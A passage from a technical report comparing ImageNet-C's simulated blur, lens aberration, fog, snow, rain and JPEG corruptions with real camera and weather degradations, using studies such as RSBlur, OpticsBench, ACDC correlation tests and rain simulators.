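| Frosted glass | Swaps pixels with random neighbours, with a light Gaussian blur before and after | Up to 1 pixel away | Up to 4 pixels away |

Simulated defocus blurs all three colour channels and every part of the image with the same disk. Motion blur smears each image in a random direction within a 90-degree range. YAMLE reimplements this step to avoid an external library, so its motion blur may differ slightly from the original's. Zoom blur leaves the centre sharp and smears everything else outwards.

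Hendrycks and Dietterich say zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Severity 1 enlarges the image by 10%, which a real camera would match by covering about 9% of the distance to the object during the exposure. With an object 10 metres away and an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the camera would have to travel at about 160 km/h.

### Light summed over the exposure

Let $S(t)$ be the light that reaches one pixel at time $t$. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Blur Interpolation Transformer for Real-World Motion from Blur*, write the blurred value as a sum over the exposure time $\tau$:

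$$B = \int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt.$$

The sensor does this sum in linear light, and the camera applies its tone curve to the result. Reversing the order changes the answer. Take the two brightness levels from the Basler example, which have linear values of 0.5 and 0.01 and encoded values of 0.73 and 0.12. If the camera shakes so that a pixel receives light from the bright surface for half the exposure and from the dark one for the other half, then

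$$\text{real: } \left(\frac{0.5 + 0.01}{2}\right)^{1/2.2} = 0.54, \qquad \text{encoded values averaged: } \frac{0.73 + 0.12}{2} = 0.43.$$

The second result is 28 levels too dark on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Because the tone curve flattens towards white, averaging different encoded values always gives too dark a result, and the error grows with the contrast between them. The error is zero on a plain wall and largest along the edges of objects. All four ImageNet-C blurs average encoded values, so they all have this error.

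The fix is to decode the picture into linear light, blur it and encode it again. White balance and colour correction are linear operations, so averaging before or after them gives the same result, as Rim and colleagues point out. The difficult step is decoding accurately. In *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring*, Wei, Ge and colleagues (2022) object that a standard gamma curve only roughly approximates a camera's real processing. They use a trained network to convert finished video frames back into approximate RAW images, average those, and use the network again to produce a finished picture.

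Even perfect decoding can't recover a clipped highlight. Suppose a distant street lamp covers one pixel and delivers 20 times the light needed to fill it. In a sharp photograph, that pixel has the maximum value, 1. If the camera shakes and drags the lamp evenly across ten pixels, each still receives twice the light it can hold, so the photograph shows a solid white streak. A program that starts from the sharp photograph can only spread the value 1 over ten pixels, which gives each 0.1, almost black. Decoding to linear light first raises this to 0.35, which is still a dim grey. Simulated defocus also loses the lamp. At severity 5 the disk covers 317 pixels, so a single white pixel adds less than one brightness level to each. In real night photographs, though, an out-of-focus lamp often appears as a large bright disk.

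Real and simulated blur also differ in shape. ImageNet-C simulates defocus and motion blur by convolution, which applies one pattern of weights to the whole image. A shaking hand moves the camera along a curve, and a person walking past a steady camera blurs while the street behind stays sharp. When the camera moves sideways, nearby objects also blur more than distant ones, an effect that *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) simulates using depth information.

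Averaging the frames of a high-speed video captures most of these variations, and researchers usually make training pictures this way for deblurring networks, which try to restore a sharp picture from a blurred one. But the camera records nothing between frames. In a widely used dataset that averages 11 frames, Zhong and colleagues found trails with visible steps and spikes instead of smooth streaks.

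### The same scenes with real and simulated blur

To find out which of these differences matter, Rim and colleagues needed real and simulated blur of the same scene at the same moment, so they built a rig with one lens and a beam splitter, which sends part of the light to each of two cameras. One camera took a single 0.1-second exposure while someone held the rig by hand. During that exposure, the other took nine sharp frames of 0.005 seconds each. A filter in front of the first camera let through only 5% of the light, so the long exposure collected about as much light as one of the short ones.

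The RSBlur dataset has 13,358 real blurred images of 697 outdoor scenes, each paired with nine sharp frames captured during the same long exposure. The fifth frame, from the middle of the exposure, is the target for deblurring. Averaging all nine frames gives a simulated version of the real blurred image.

Rim and colleagues then trained the same deblurring network, SRN-DeblurNet, on different versions of the blur and tested it each time on 3,360 real blurred photographs. Slightly under half of these contained a substantial number of clipped pixels. The simulated versions add or remove one cause at a time, except that the last step changes the type of noise and the camera processing together. Scores are PSNR in decibels:

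| Training pictures | All test photographs | With clipped highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine frames, encoded values averaged | 30.12 | 28.67 | 31.47 |
| Nine frames, averaged in linear light | 30.90 | 29.60 | 32.13 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise | 31.69 | 30.18 | 33.11 |
| 65 frames, averaged in linear light | 30.20 | 29.06 | 31.27 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise | 31.77 | 30.28 | 33.17 |
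| The same, with simulated highlights | 31.83 | 30.47 | 33.12 |
| 65 frames, highlights, sensor noise and camera processing | 32.06 | 30.74 | 33.30 |
| Real blurred photographs | 32.53 | 31.20 | 33.78 |

Accounting for the tone curve raised the score by 0.8 dB. To fill the gaps in the blur trails, a second network generated intermediate frames between the nine real ones, bringing the total to 65. Without added noise, the extra frames lowered the score by 0.7 dB.

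Rim and colleagues' explanation is that averaging more frames removes more noise. A real blurred photograph in RSBlur has about as much noise as one sharp frame, since it collected about as much light. An average of nine frames would have about a third as much, and an average of 65 has even less. A network trained on such clean pictures hasn't learned to separate blur from noise, but real photographs contain both. When noise was added to the training pictures, filling the gaps between frames helped slightly, by 0.08 dB.

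The stepped trails hardly mattered here compared with the missing noise, even though they are the easiest flaw to see. The added noise had a typical standard deviation of 0.0112 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a seventh of that of the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

Clipped highlights had a smaller effect. The sharp frames don't record a lamp's true brightness, so Rim and colleagues guessed it. They marked the clipped pixels in each frame, averaged the marks across the frames, multiplied the result by a random factor between 0.25 and 1.75, and added it to the blurred picture. In the version with Gaussian noise, this gained 0.2 dB on photographs with clipped highlights. Copying the highlights from the real blurred photograph, the best any such guess could do, gained 0.3 dB.

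The complete simulation closed about four fifths of the gap between the crudest version and real training data. The remaining 0.5 dB is small compared with the gain from choosing a better network. Of the six networks that Rim and colleagues trained on the real blurred photographs, the best scored 33.98 dB, which is 1.4 dB more than SRN-DeblurNet.

These scores all measure how well a network restores an image, not how well it recognizes what the image shows. A slight mismatch in noise lowers a deblurring network's score because every pixel counts, but a classifier may still give the correct label. The 1,000 real blurry photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected do test recognition, but they have no matched sharp frames, so they can't be used to separate the causes of errors. Some evidence suggests that classifiers, too, respond to the kind of blur and not only to its amount. Hendrycks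 and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which further training on one type of blur was not enough to make a classifier handle other types.

### Real blur from the wrong camera

Real data could make up for any slight shortfall in simulation, but it comes from a particular camera. Rim and colleagues compared two earlier collections of real blur. RealBlur consists mostly of night-time photographs taken with a Sony A7R III at half-second exposures, and BSD consists of video from a machine-vision camera with exposures of 8 to 24 milliseconds. Rim and colleagues also simulated blur from the sharp frames of GoPro, a set of high-speed action-camera videos.

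| Training pictures | Tested on RealBlur | Tested on BSD |
|---|---|---|
| Real blur from RealBlur | 30.79 | 29.67 |
| Real blur from BSD | 28.66 | 33.35 |
| GoPro frames averaged in linear light | 28.93 | 29.65 |
| The same, with interpolated frames and Gaussian noise | 29.17 | 31.19 |
| The same, with simulated highlights | 29.95 | 31.41 |
| The same, with the Sony's noise and processing | 30.32 | 30.48 |

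Real blur from the wrong camera lowered scores by 2.1 dB on RealBlur and 3.7 dB on BSD, and did worse on both tests than simulated blur with generic noise and highlights. Rim and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in camera processing, and the mixed effect of the Sony's settings supports this explanation. But the exposure times also differ by a factor of at least 20, and one collection is mostly of dark scenes, so processing is unlikely to be the only cause.

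The simulation errors that matter most also vary with the test set, so a single ranking of them would be misleading. On BSD, adding noise improved results by 1.1 dB and adding highlights by 0.2 dB. On RealBlur, which includes street lamps and lit signs, noise added 0.25 dB and highlights 0.8 dB.

Rim and colleagues blurred single GoPro frames by convolution, the method that ImageNet-C uses. They applied one randomly generated camera-shake pattern across each whole frame, which ignores depth and moving subjects. A deblurring model trained on these images scored 29.28 dB on RealBlur when the blur was applied in linear light with nothing else simulated. Adding noise, highlights and the Sony camera's processing raised the score to 30.75 dB, practically the same as training on RealBlur's own photographs. Perhaps surprisingly, a simple blur shape was good enough for RealBlur's mostly static night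 scenes once the rest of the camera was simulated well. On BSD, the model trained on the same images scored only 29.72 dB.

### Checking simulated blur by its loss of detail

Al Shafi and Alam (2026), in *iPhoneBlur*, instead compared a property of the simulated pictures directly with real blur. They made 7,400 pairs of blurred and sharp pictures from 51 high-speed iPhone 17 Pro videos, averaging 3 to 21 frames in linear light to make each blurred picture. They measured the fine detail in each picture as the average difference in brightness between a pixel and its neighbours. They expressed the loss of detail as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the sharp and blurred averages divided by the typical spread among pictures.

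The paper's simulated blur had $d = 2.32$, compared with 2.24 for the real blur in RealBlur-J, one of the two versions of RealBlur. The paper presents this similarity as evidence that its simulation is realistic. Three older simulated sets had values from 2.45 to 2.81.

This is a weak statistical match on one property. RealBlur-R, the other version, had a value of only 0.68, so the two sets of real blur differ from each other far more than iPhoneBlur differs from the nearer of them. (Al Shafi and Alam list the two versions as coming from a Canon and a Nikon, but Rim and colleagues, whose group made RealBlur, report using a single Sony model.) The measure also reflects how much detail is missing, not the shape of the blur, so a disk and a streak could score the same. The experimenters controlled the amount of blur by choosing the number of frames for each picture to reach a target PSNR. The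 value of $d$ rose from 2.10 for their easy pictures to 2.64 for their hard ones, so a different mix would have given a different average.

The same problem affects their main comparison between cameras, which doesn't hold the amount of blur constant. Six deblurring networks trained on GoPro scored 31.6 to 34.0 dB on GoPro's test pictures but only 25.2 to 26.9 dB on iPhoneBlur. The blurred iPhone pictures average about 26 dB before any processing, so the networks hardly improved them. Al Shafi and Alam attribute the drop to differences between action cameras and phones. That may be part of it, but the iPhone pictures could simply be more blurred.

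### Blur from the lens

A perfect lens would focus light from a distant point into one tiny spot. A real lens spreads it into a patch called the point spread function (PSF), whose shape depends on the lens's aberrations. Astigmatism stretches the point in one direction, coma gives it a comet-like tail, and spherical aberration surrounds it with a halo. The PSF usually grows and changes shape from the centre of the picture to the corners. It also differs between colours, which leaves reddish or bluish fringes along edges. ImageNet-C's disk models an aberration-free lens focused at the wrong distance, so it has none of these features.

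Kamann and Rother used optical design software to generate three point spread functions (PSFs) whose blur increases away from the centre, and applied them to the Cityscapes street photographs. Most of the 12 networks they tested lost only about two points of mIoU to this lens blur, largely because they overlooked distant people or confused them with similar classes such as cyclists. Their Xception-71 network, for example, scored 78.6% on clean pictures, 76.4% with lens blur and 60.9% with ImageNet-C's disk-shaped defocus blur, averaged over severities. Kamann and Rother do not describe matching the strength of the two blurs, so these scores do not show whether a disk is harder for the network than a realistic PSF of the same size.

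Across the 12 networks, the rank correlation between lens blur and defocus is 0.78, while that between lens blur and clean pictures is 0.96. Clean scores would therefore have been a better guide than defocus scores for choosing a network to use with these lenses. PSPNet, for example, came second both on clean pictures and with lens blur, but seventh with defocus.

A poorer lens reduces detection accuracy more. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) lists an experiment with 10,000 street photographs that simulated a Cooke triplet, a simple lens with three glass elements. The simulated lens lowered an object detector's average precision from 61% to between 54% and 55%, and different approximations of the lens gave nearly the same result.

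To test the shape of blur separately from its strength, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built OpticsBench. They describe an aberration by the wavefront error $W$, which is how far each part of the light wave leaving the lens runs ahead of or behind a perfect wave. They write $W$ as a sum of standard shapes $Z_i$, called Zernike polynomials, and calculate the PSF from it:

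$$W = \lambda \sum_i A_i Z_i, \qquad h = \left|\mathcal{F}\left\{C\, e^{-2\pi i W/\lambda}\right\}\right|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $A_i$ is the amount of each aberration, $C$ is the circular opening of the lens and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The $i$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit. Since $\lambda$ and $A_i$ can vary with colour, red, green and blue each have their own PSF.

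Müller and colleagues adjusted the coefficients in steps of a tenth of a wavelength until each point spread function (PSF) matched the ImageNet-C disk of the same severity as closely as possible. Their criteria included PSNR and the spatial frequency at which half the contrast remains. They used these PSFs to blur the ImageNet validation photographs, producing four corruptions at five severities (a million images), and tested 70 networks on them.

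At severity 5, astigmatism lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by almost 65 percentage points. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment lost 52 points, so that training helped against a blur it did not include. The hardest blur shapes differed between networks, and the networks' ranking changed from one blur to another. Müller and colleagues conclude that disk-shaped blur is only a weak proxy for robustness to lens aberrations. Imperfectly matched blur strengths could explain some of the differences in accuracy, since no set of measurements guarantees that two blurs are equally strong for a network. They are a less convincing explanation for the changes in ranking.

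A training experiment also suggests that the shape of a blur matters as well as its amount. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding the OpticsBench blurs to training raised the accuracy of the ResNeXt-50 network on blurred images by an average of 21.7 points. The gain was smallest for the ImageNet-C disk blur, the only shape missing from the training images.

A drawback of matching the ImageNet-C disk is that the disk is very large. At severity 5 it is 21 pixels across in a 224-pixel picture, equivalent to about 280 pixels in a photograph 3,000 pixels high. Reducing that photograph to 224 pixels would shrink a 3-pixel lens blur to about a quarter of a pixel. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that real lens blur would be smaller for a whole picture, but argue that their severities could still apply to small objects such as distant pedestrians. Their argument fits the mistakes Kamann and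 Rother saw. OpticsBench also uses one PSF for each entire picture and mostly one aberration at a time, while real lenses mix aberrations.

The successor study, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), adds a second benchmark, LensCorruptions, based on published designs of photographic lenses. A program traces light through each design for three wavelengths, at five distances from the centre of the picture and in three directions. The researchers selected 100 of 718 lenses to cover the whole range of quality. A lens design doesn't specify the sensor's pixel size, so they assumed a size at which the finest pattern the sensor can record keeps, on average, 20% of its contrast. A blurrier lens therefore gets larger pixels, and the strength of the blur in the final picture depends partly on this assumption.

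Müller and colleagues again report that the performance of more than 70 classification and object detection models varies significantly between lens blurs. They simulate these blurs from real lens designs, as if each lens were built exactly to plan. They argue that a manufactured lens differs from its design only by production tolerances. Yet they worry about the cameras in cars because of production tolerances, heat and ageing, and LensCorruptions includes none of the three.

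## Does simulated weather predict performance in real weather?

Weather changes the scene in front of the lens as well as the light. Snow covers the road, rain makes it reflect, and both usually come with a grey sky and no sharp shadows. A program that adds weather to a photo of a dry street has to generate all of these changes. ImageNet-C covers a small part of them with four corruptions (fog, frost, snow and brightness) and does not include rain.

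### How ImageNet-C makes weather

The settings below come from YAMLE's copy of the code, with pixel values $y$ again running from 0 to 1.

To make fog, the program generates a random cloud pattern $m$, a grey texture with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It starts from a coarse grid and fills in ever finer points, each of them an average of its neighbours plus a random offset. It then adds the pattern to the picture with weight $c$ and scales the sum back down. If the picture's brightest value is 1, the result is

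$$y_{\text{fog}} = \frac{1}{1+c}\,y + \frac{c}{1+c}\,m.$$

The weight $c$ rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5, so the original picture keeps 40% of its contrast at the weakest setting and 25% at the strongest. Severities 3 and 4 both use $c = 2.5$ and differ only in how rough the clouds are.

To simulate frost, the program picks one of five stored frost pictures, crops a random piece and adds it to the photograph. At severity 3, it multiplies the pixel values of both images by 0.7 before adding them. The sum can exceed the maximum pixel value of 1, so bright details under thick frost clip to white.

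To simulate snow, ImageNet-C's program scatters random specks, enlarges them into flakes and smears them in one direction to suggest falling. It adds this layer twice, the second time upside down. It also makes the whole picture paler. At severity 3, before any flakes are added, black rises from 0 to 0.15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and mid-grey rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. The program doesn't add settled snow to any surface. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, similarly criticises rain streaks pasted onto pictures because they leave the original's direct sunlight and cast shadows in place. ImageNet-C's snow also leaves the sunlight and shadows in a photograph of a sunny beach.

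The brightness corruption, the simplest of the four, adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's largest colour value and clips the result at 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant it to represent changes in daylight, but it only makes images brighter.

### What fog does with distance

The usual physical model of fog, known as Koschmieder's law, mixes two sources of light:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

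Here $J$ is the light an object would send to the camera in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the object's distance, and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through.

ImageNet-C's formula has the same form, with $t = 1/(1+c)$ and the cloud pattern in place of $A$. But real fog has a fairly even brightness, while the pattern goes down to black, so the simulated fog darkens some patches of the picture. The simulated $t$ is also the same across the whole picture.

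Take $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, which gives a visibility of about 100 metres if we define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light remains. For a car 10 metres away and another 100 metres away,

$$t(10) = e^{-0.3} = 0.74, \qquad t(100) = e^{-3} = 0.05.$$

In real fog, a nearby car looks slightly pale and a distant one almost vanishes. At severity 3, ImageNet-C applies the same transmission, $t = 0.29$, to both cars, as if everything in the street were 42 metres from the camera. This makes the nearby car too faint and the distant one much too visible. *3D Common Corruptions* uses estimated depth to avoid this.

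A constant $t$ is less of a problem in a typical ImageNet photograph, where a single object fills much of the frame at roughly one distance, but the fog would have to be implausibly dense. A bird 3 metres away would lose as much contrast as severity 3 removes only if visibility were about 7 metres. Becker and colleagues point out that physical fog models let a tester set severity by density or visibility. Severity 3 in ImageNet-C does not correspond to any particular weather.

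### Testing the proxy on real streets

These recipes are unrealistic, but they could still rank models correctly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested this for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image.

Their real-weather images came from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of 4,006 street pictures, with 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow and 1,006 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues drove around Switzerland with an action camera, recording one condition at a time and keeping only the stretches where it was intense. In fog, rain and snow, the camera was behind the windscreen. They later drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match every bad-weather picture with a clear one. Annotators first labelled what they could see in the bad-weather picture, then used the clear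 picture and the original video to label the rest. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per picture.

Agnihotri and colleagues took networks trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They tested each network on ACDC and on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They list 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts image features), ranging from the 2015 U-Net to the 2023 InternImage. They ran some at two picture sizes, so their plots contain more than 26 points.

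The score is again mean intersection over union (mIoU), which gives every class equal weight, so buses count as much as road even though they cover far fewer pixels.

Agnihotri and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when the models' scores on the two tests fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The last column below, added for this report, gives the usual 95% interval for 26 independent models.

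| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Snow has the highest correlation, even though the simulated flakes fall on bare streets and, as Agnihotri and colleagues remark, look different from real snow to a human observer. A corruption can look wrong and still rank models well, presumably because it exposes the same weaknesses in the networks as real weather does. The correlation suggests that simulated and real snow rank models similarly, but it doesn't show that they cause similar amounts of error, because it could be the same whether simulated snow lowered scores by 5 points or 40.

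Performance in simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and performance in simulated frost predicted it better. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that networks may respond similarly to fog and to a half-transparent layer of frost. Another possible reason is that frost hides some parts of a picture and leaves others legible. Real fog does this too, because it hides distant objects more than near ones, but a constant $t$ can't reproduce the effect. The intervals for frost and fog overlap, so frost's better result could also be due to chance.

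A similar result comes from crowd counting, where programs estimate the number of people in a picture. *CrowdCC* (2026) used only simulated corruptions and compared how much each one hurt a set of models. Among 253 pairs of corruptions, lens flare and depth-aware haze had the most similar effects, with a correlation of 0.944, although they have different causes. A corruption's name therefore doesn't reliably show which real fault it can stand in for.

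The low figure for night is less surprising. Adding light to a daytime picture is nearly the opposite of night, and even darkening it would leave out the noise of a real low-light photograph. The 0.270 mainly shows that simulated brightness was a poor match for night. ACDC does not test how well it imitates bright daylight.

### The case for the proxy, and its weak points

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. This conclusion has considerable support. The average score over the 15 corruptions accounts for more than half of the variation between models on ACDC ($0.759^2 = 0.58$), even though ACDC pictures come from another camera, often through wet glass, and most of the corruptions have nothing to do with weather. Each model's worst score among the 15 predicted ACDC performance slightly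 better than its average did. Correlations for two other accuracy measures ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, so the result does not depend on mIoU. Labelling ACDC took about 13,000 hours, at 3.3 hours per picture, so a team with 30 candidate networks could sensibly use simulated corruptions to discard the worst of them before running real tests.

The evidence is too narrow to support the stronger claim that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to collect such pictures. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats this claim based on the same kind of comparison with ACDC.

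All the results use severity 3, which Agnihotri and colleagues chose because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They acknowledge that other severities would be worth testing. All the images show streets seen from a car, where distance matters more than in most ImageNet photographs, so simulated fog could be a better or worse proxy when testing classifiers than when testing these networks.

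The fog, rain, snow and night pictures also show different scenes. If the foggy routes had more open country and the snowy ones more houses, the places would account for part of the difference between 0.349 and 0.867. This problem is common with real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), which simulates fog for driving research, notes that real fog comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scene content. ACDC's matched clear pictures could partly solve the problem by letting a tester measure how much each network's score drops between the clear and foggy versions of a street, but Agnihotri and colleagues correlate only the bad-weather scores. The matching is also imperfect, and *WeatherProof* (2024) points to inconsistencies between the paired pictures.

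The mix of networks may also raise the correlations. Of the 26 networks, 12 use a ResNet or U-Net backbone and 14 use newer ones. If the newer networks do better in both simulated and real weather, the gap between the two groups will by itself produce a positive correlation. The simulated scores may then be little help in choosing among the newer networks, which is the choice most people face.

### Is clean accuracy just as good?

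The most serious gap is that the correlations, unlike effective robustness, are not corrected for accuracy on clean pictures. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) provide the missing comparison in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They tested 40 networks trained on Cityscapes to find which easy-to-run test best predicted the networks' mIoU on each part of ACDC.

The candidates included ImageNet-C's fog and a physical simulator from the ACDC team that uses the scattering model with depth. Loiseau and colleagues' own method generates new images instead of altering photographs. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with an add-on trained to follow the label maps of Cityscapes, so a prompt such as "in fog" produces a new foggy street with known labels. They tried this with SD 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

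They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how similar the test pictures were to pictures of real fog. FID compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of their features in a trained recognition network, and a lower score means the sets are more alike.

| Test pictures | Correlation with real fog | FID to real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes with ImageNet-C fog | 0.70 | 191.1 |
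| Generated with SD 1.5 | 0.77 | 163.3 |
| Clean Cityscapes | 0.78 | 184.8 |
| Cityscapes with physical fog | 0.82 | 182.8 |
| Generated with SDXL | 0.89 | – |

Performance on ImageNet-C's fog predicted performance in real fog slightly less well than performance on clean pictures did. With 40 networks, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.62 to 0.88, so the differences among the first four rows of the table could be chance. Still, adding ImageNet-C's fog to the test pictures would not have measurably helped someone choose a network for foggy roads. Simulated fog is also further from real fog than clean pictures are, as measured by FID. The same is true of snow, where the FID from real snow is 210.7 for simulated snow and 194.8 for clean pictures.

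Loiseau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 for ImageNet-C fog, twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for nominally the same comparison. The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference, and the fog severity may also have differed. The correlation therefore depends on the test setup as well as the corruption.

Clean accuracy predicts real performance much less well in harsher conditions. At night, performance on the SD 1.5 images had a correlation of 0.85 with real performance, more than double that of clean Cityscapes. For snow, the correlation was also 0.85, again clearly higher than for clean images. This supports Agnihotri and colleagues' case for snow, since clean accuracy is unlikely to explain a correlation as high as 0.867, though this would be worth checking on their own 26 networks.

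Simulated images that resemble real ones more closely do not necessarily rank networks more accurately. Loiseau and colleagues also tried an older generative network trained on real bad-weather images. Its snow scenes had an FID of 225.6, worse than ImageNet-C's snow, yet they ranked the 40 networks well, with a correlation of 0.81. In fog, SD 1.5 had a much better FID than the physical simulator but a slightly lower correlation. This is partly because FID also depends on street layout, which differs between Cityscapes and ACDC.

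*Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) describes a method that trains a network on digitally altered Cityscapes images. The network outperformed those trained with competing methods on ACDC's fog, rain and snow images, but not on its night images.

### Rain

ImageNet-C has no rain, so the evidence here comes from purpose-built rain simulators. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these with the real rain in ACDC. PBR draws physically modelled streaks, and Cityscapes-Rain adds streaks and fog. TPSeNCE is a generative network that learned from photographs and can make surfaces look wet. CascadeRS, the paper's own simulator, estimates depth and finds the ground in each picture, then adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks in that order.

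They ran an object detector trained on Cityscapes on all of them and scored it by average precision.

| Test pictures | FID to real rain | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Cityscapes | 117.8 | 32.2 |
| Cityscapes-Rain, light | 144.7 | 35.6 |
| Cityscapes-Rain, heavy | 157.9 | 29.7 |
| TPSeNCE | 111.8 | 28.0 |
| PBR, lightest | 115.6 | 28.0 |
| PBR, medium | 194.8 | 20.5 |
| PBR, heaviest | 299.2 | 11.7 |
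| CascadeRS, lightest | 99.1 | 30.8 |
| CascadeRS, heaviest | 164.8 | 19.9 |
| Real rain (ACDC) | – | 19.1 |

Simulated rain can therefore cost this detector 20 points or apparently improve it, depending on the program and its setting. (The improvement is probably an artefact. Cityscapes-Rain covers a limited selection of scenes, which may be easier.)

Tuning CascadeRS's rain intensity to match the detector's score in real rain makes the images less similar to real rain by FID. The lightest simulated rain is the most similar by this measure but barely affects the detector. The heaviest reproduces the detector's real-rain score to within a point, but its FID similarity to real rain is lower than that of dry-street images.

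The matching score also combines errors that cancel out. In CascadeRS's heaviest rain, the detector scored 1.1% on small objects, compared with 3.8% in real rain; 14.2% on medium ones, compared with 21.5%; and 46.8% on large ones, compared with 41.7%. The simulation makes small objects, which are often distant, too hard to detect and large ones too easy. It also leaves out the raindrops on the windscreen that often appear in ACDC. ACDC shows different streets from Cityscapes, so the drop from 32.2% on clean Cityscapes to 19.1% in real rain is not all due to rain.

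Tuning a simulation to measured properties of real weather does not establish that it predicts performance in real weather either. *CrowdCC* adjusted its rain and snow until two appearance statistics for each fell within the range of real bad-weather pictures, but states that this does not test whether models would rank the same way in real weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which evaluates test facilities that spray real water, makes separate comparisons with natural rain for the distribution of drops and for the response of the driving system's sensors.

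Tijink and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that simulation helps with ranking networks. They compared two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. GCNet had the better mIoU on clean images, 71.6% against 68.1% for SegFormer-B2, but in real rain it scored 35.5% against SegFormer-B2's 42.6%, so clean accuracy was a poor basis for choosing between them. The CascadeRS simulation reduced GCNet's accuracy more than SegFormer-B2's, as real rain did.

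Much of the drop in segmentation scores under simulated rain came from the wet road. When Tijink and colleagues added the effects one at a time, reflections lowered scores more than streaks and fog had, and puddles lowered them slightly further. The same seems to be true of real rain. Replacing 30% of the training pictures with CascadeRS versions raised SegFormer-B2's intersection over union in real rain by 10 points for road and 13 for pavement, and GCNet's by 19 and 23. But SegFormer-B2 lost 13 points on buses, and its mIoU hardly changed. In a separate test, mixing in a smaller share of Cityscapes-Rain pictures, which have streaks and fog but no wet surfaces, lowered SegFormer-B2's mIoU in real rain from 42.6% to 38.8%.

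## How does a JPEG corruption differ from the compression real pictures undergo?

ImageNet-C creates its JPEG corruption with the same algorithm that cameras and websites use, so the faults it produces are real, whereas its snow is only an imitation. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, used three of the 15 corruptions to test chatbots that can read images, and picked JPEG compression as the most realistic of them all. The simulation can still differ from real compression in its strength and in what happens to the picture before and after it is compressed.

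### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder works in six steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. It may store the colour channels at lower resolution, because people see fine detail mostly in brightness. This is chroma subsampling. *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (2018) lists three options: 4:4:4 keeps every colour value, 4:2:2 halves the horizontal resolution, and 4:2:0 halves it in both directions.
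3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value.
4. It describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns.
5. It divides the weight of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. This is quantisation, which causes most of the damage.
6. It packs the rounded numbers into a compact code without further loss.

If $f(x,y)$ is a value in the block after step 3, the weights in step 4 are

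$$F(u,v) = \frac{C(u)\,C(v)}{4} \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and every other $C$ is 1. The numbers $u$ and $v$ count the half-waves across and down the block. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the block's average.

The quality setting, from 1 to 100, changes the table. Common software multiplies an example table from the JPEG standard by $50/q$ for a quality $q$ below 50, and by $2 - q/50$ from 50 up. *X-pire!* (2011) prints the brightness table that Facebook used at the time, and all 64 of its numbers match the example table scaled to quality 85.

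Take a patch of sky that darkens steadily from left to right, by two levels per pixel. One block runs from 149 down to 135, and the next from 133 down to 119. In the first block, only a few weights differ noticeably from zero:

| Pattern | Weight | Divisor at quality 85 | Restored value | Divisor at quality 7 | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, $F(0,0)$ | 112 | 5 | 110 | 114 | 114 |
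| One half-wave across, $F(1,0)$ | 36.4 | 3 | 36 | 79 | 0 |
| Three half-waves across, $F(3,0)$ | 3.8 | 5 | 5 | 114 | 0 |

At quality 85, every decoded pixel is within one level of the original. At quality 7, the gradient rounds to zero and only the average remains, so the whole block becomes a flat 142 and the next block a flat 128. The sky had a step of 2 levels between these blocks, but the decoded image has a step of 14. The same thing happens at every block edge, which produces the blocking that people notice in bad JPEGs.

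### ImageNet-C's quality settings

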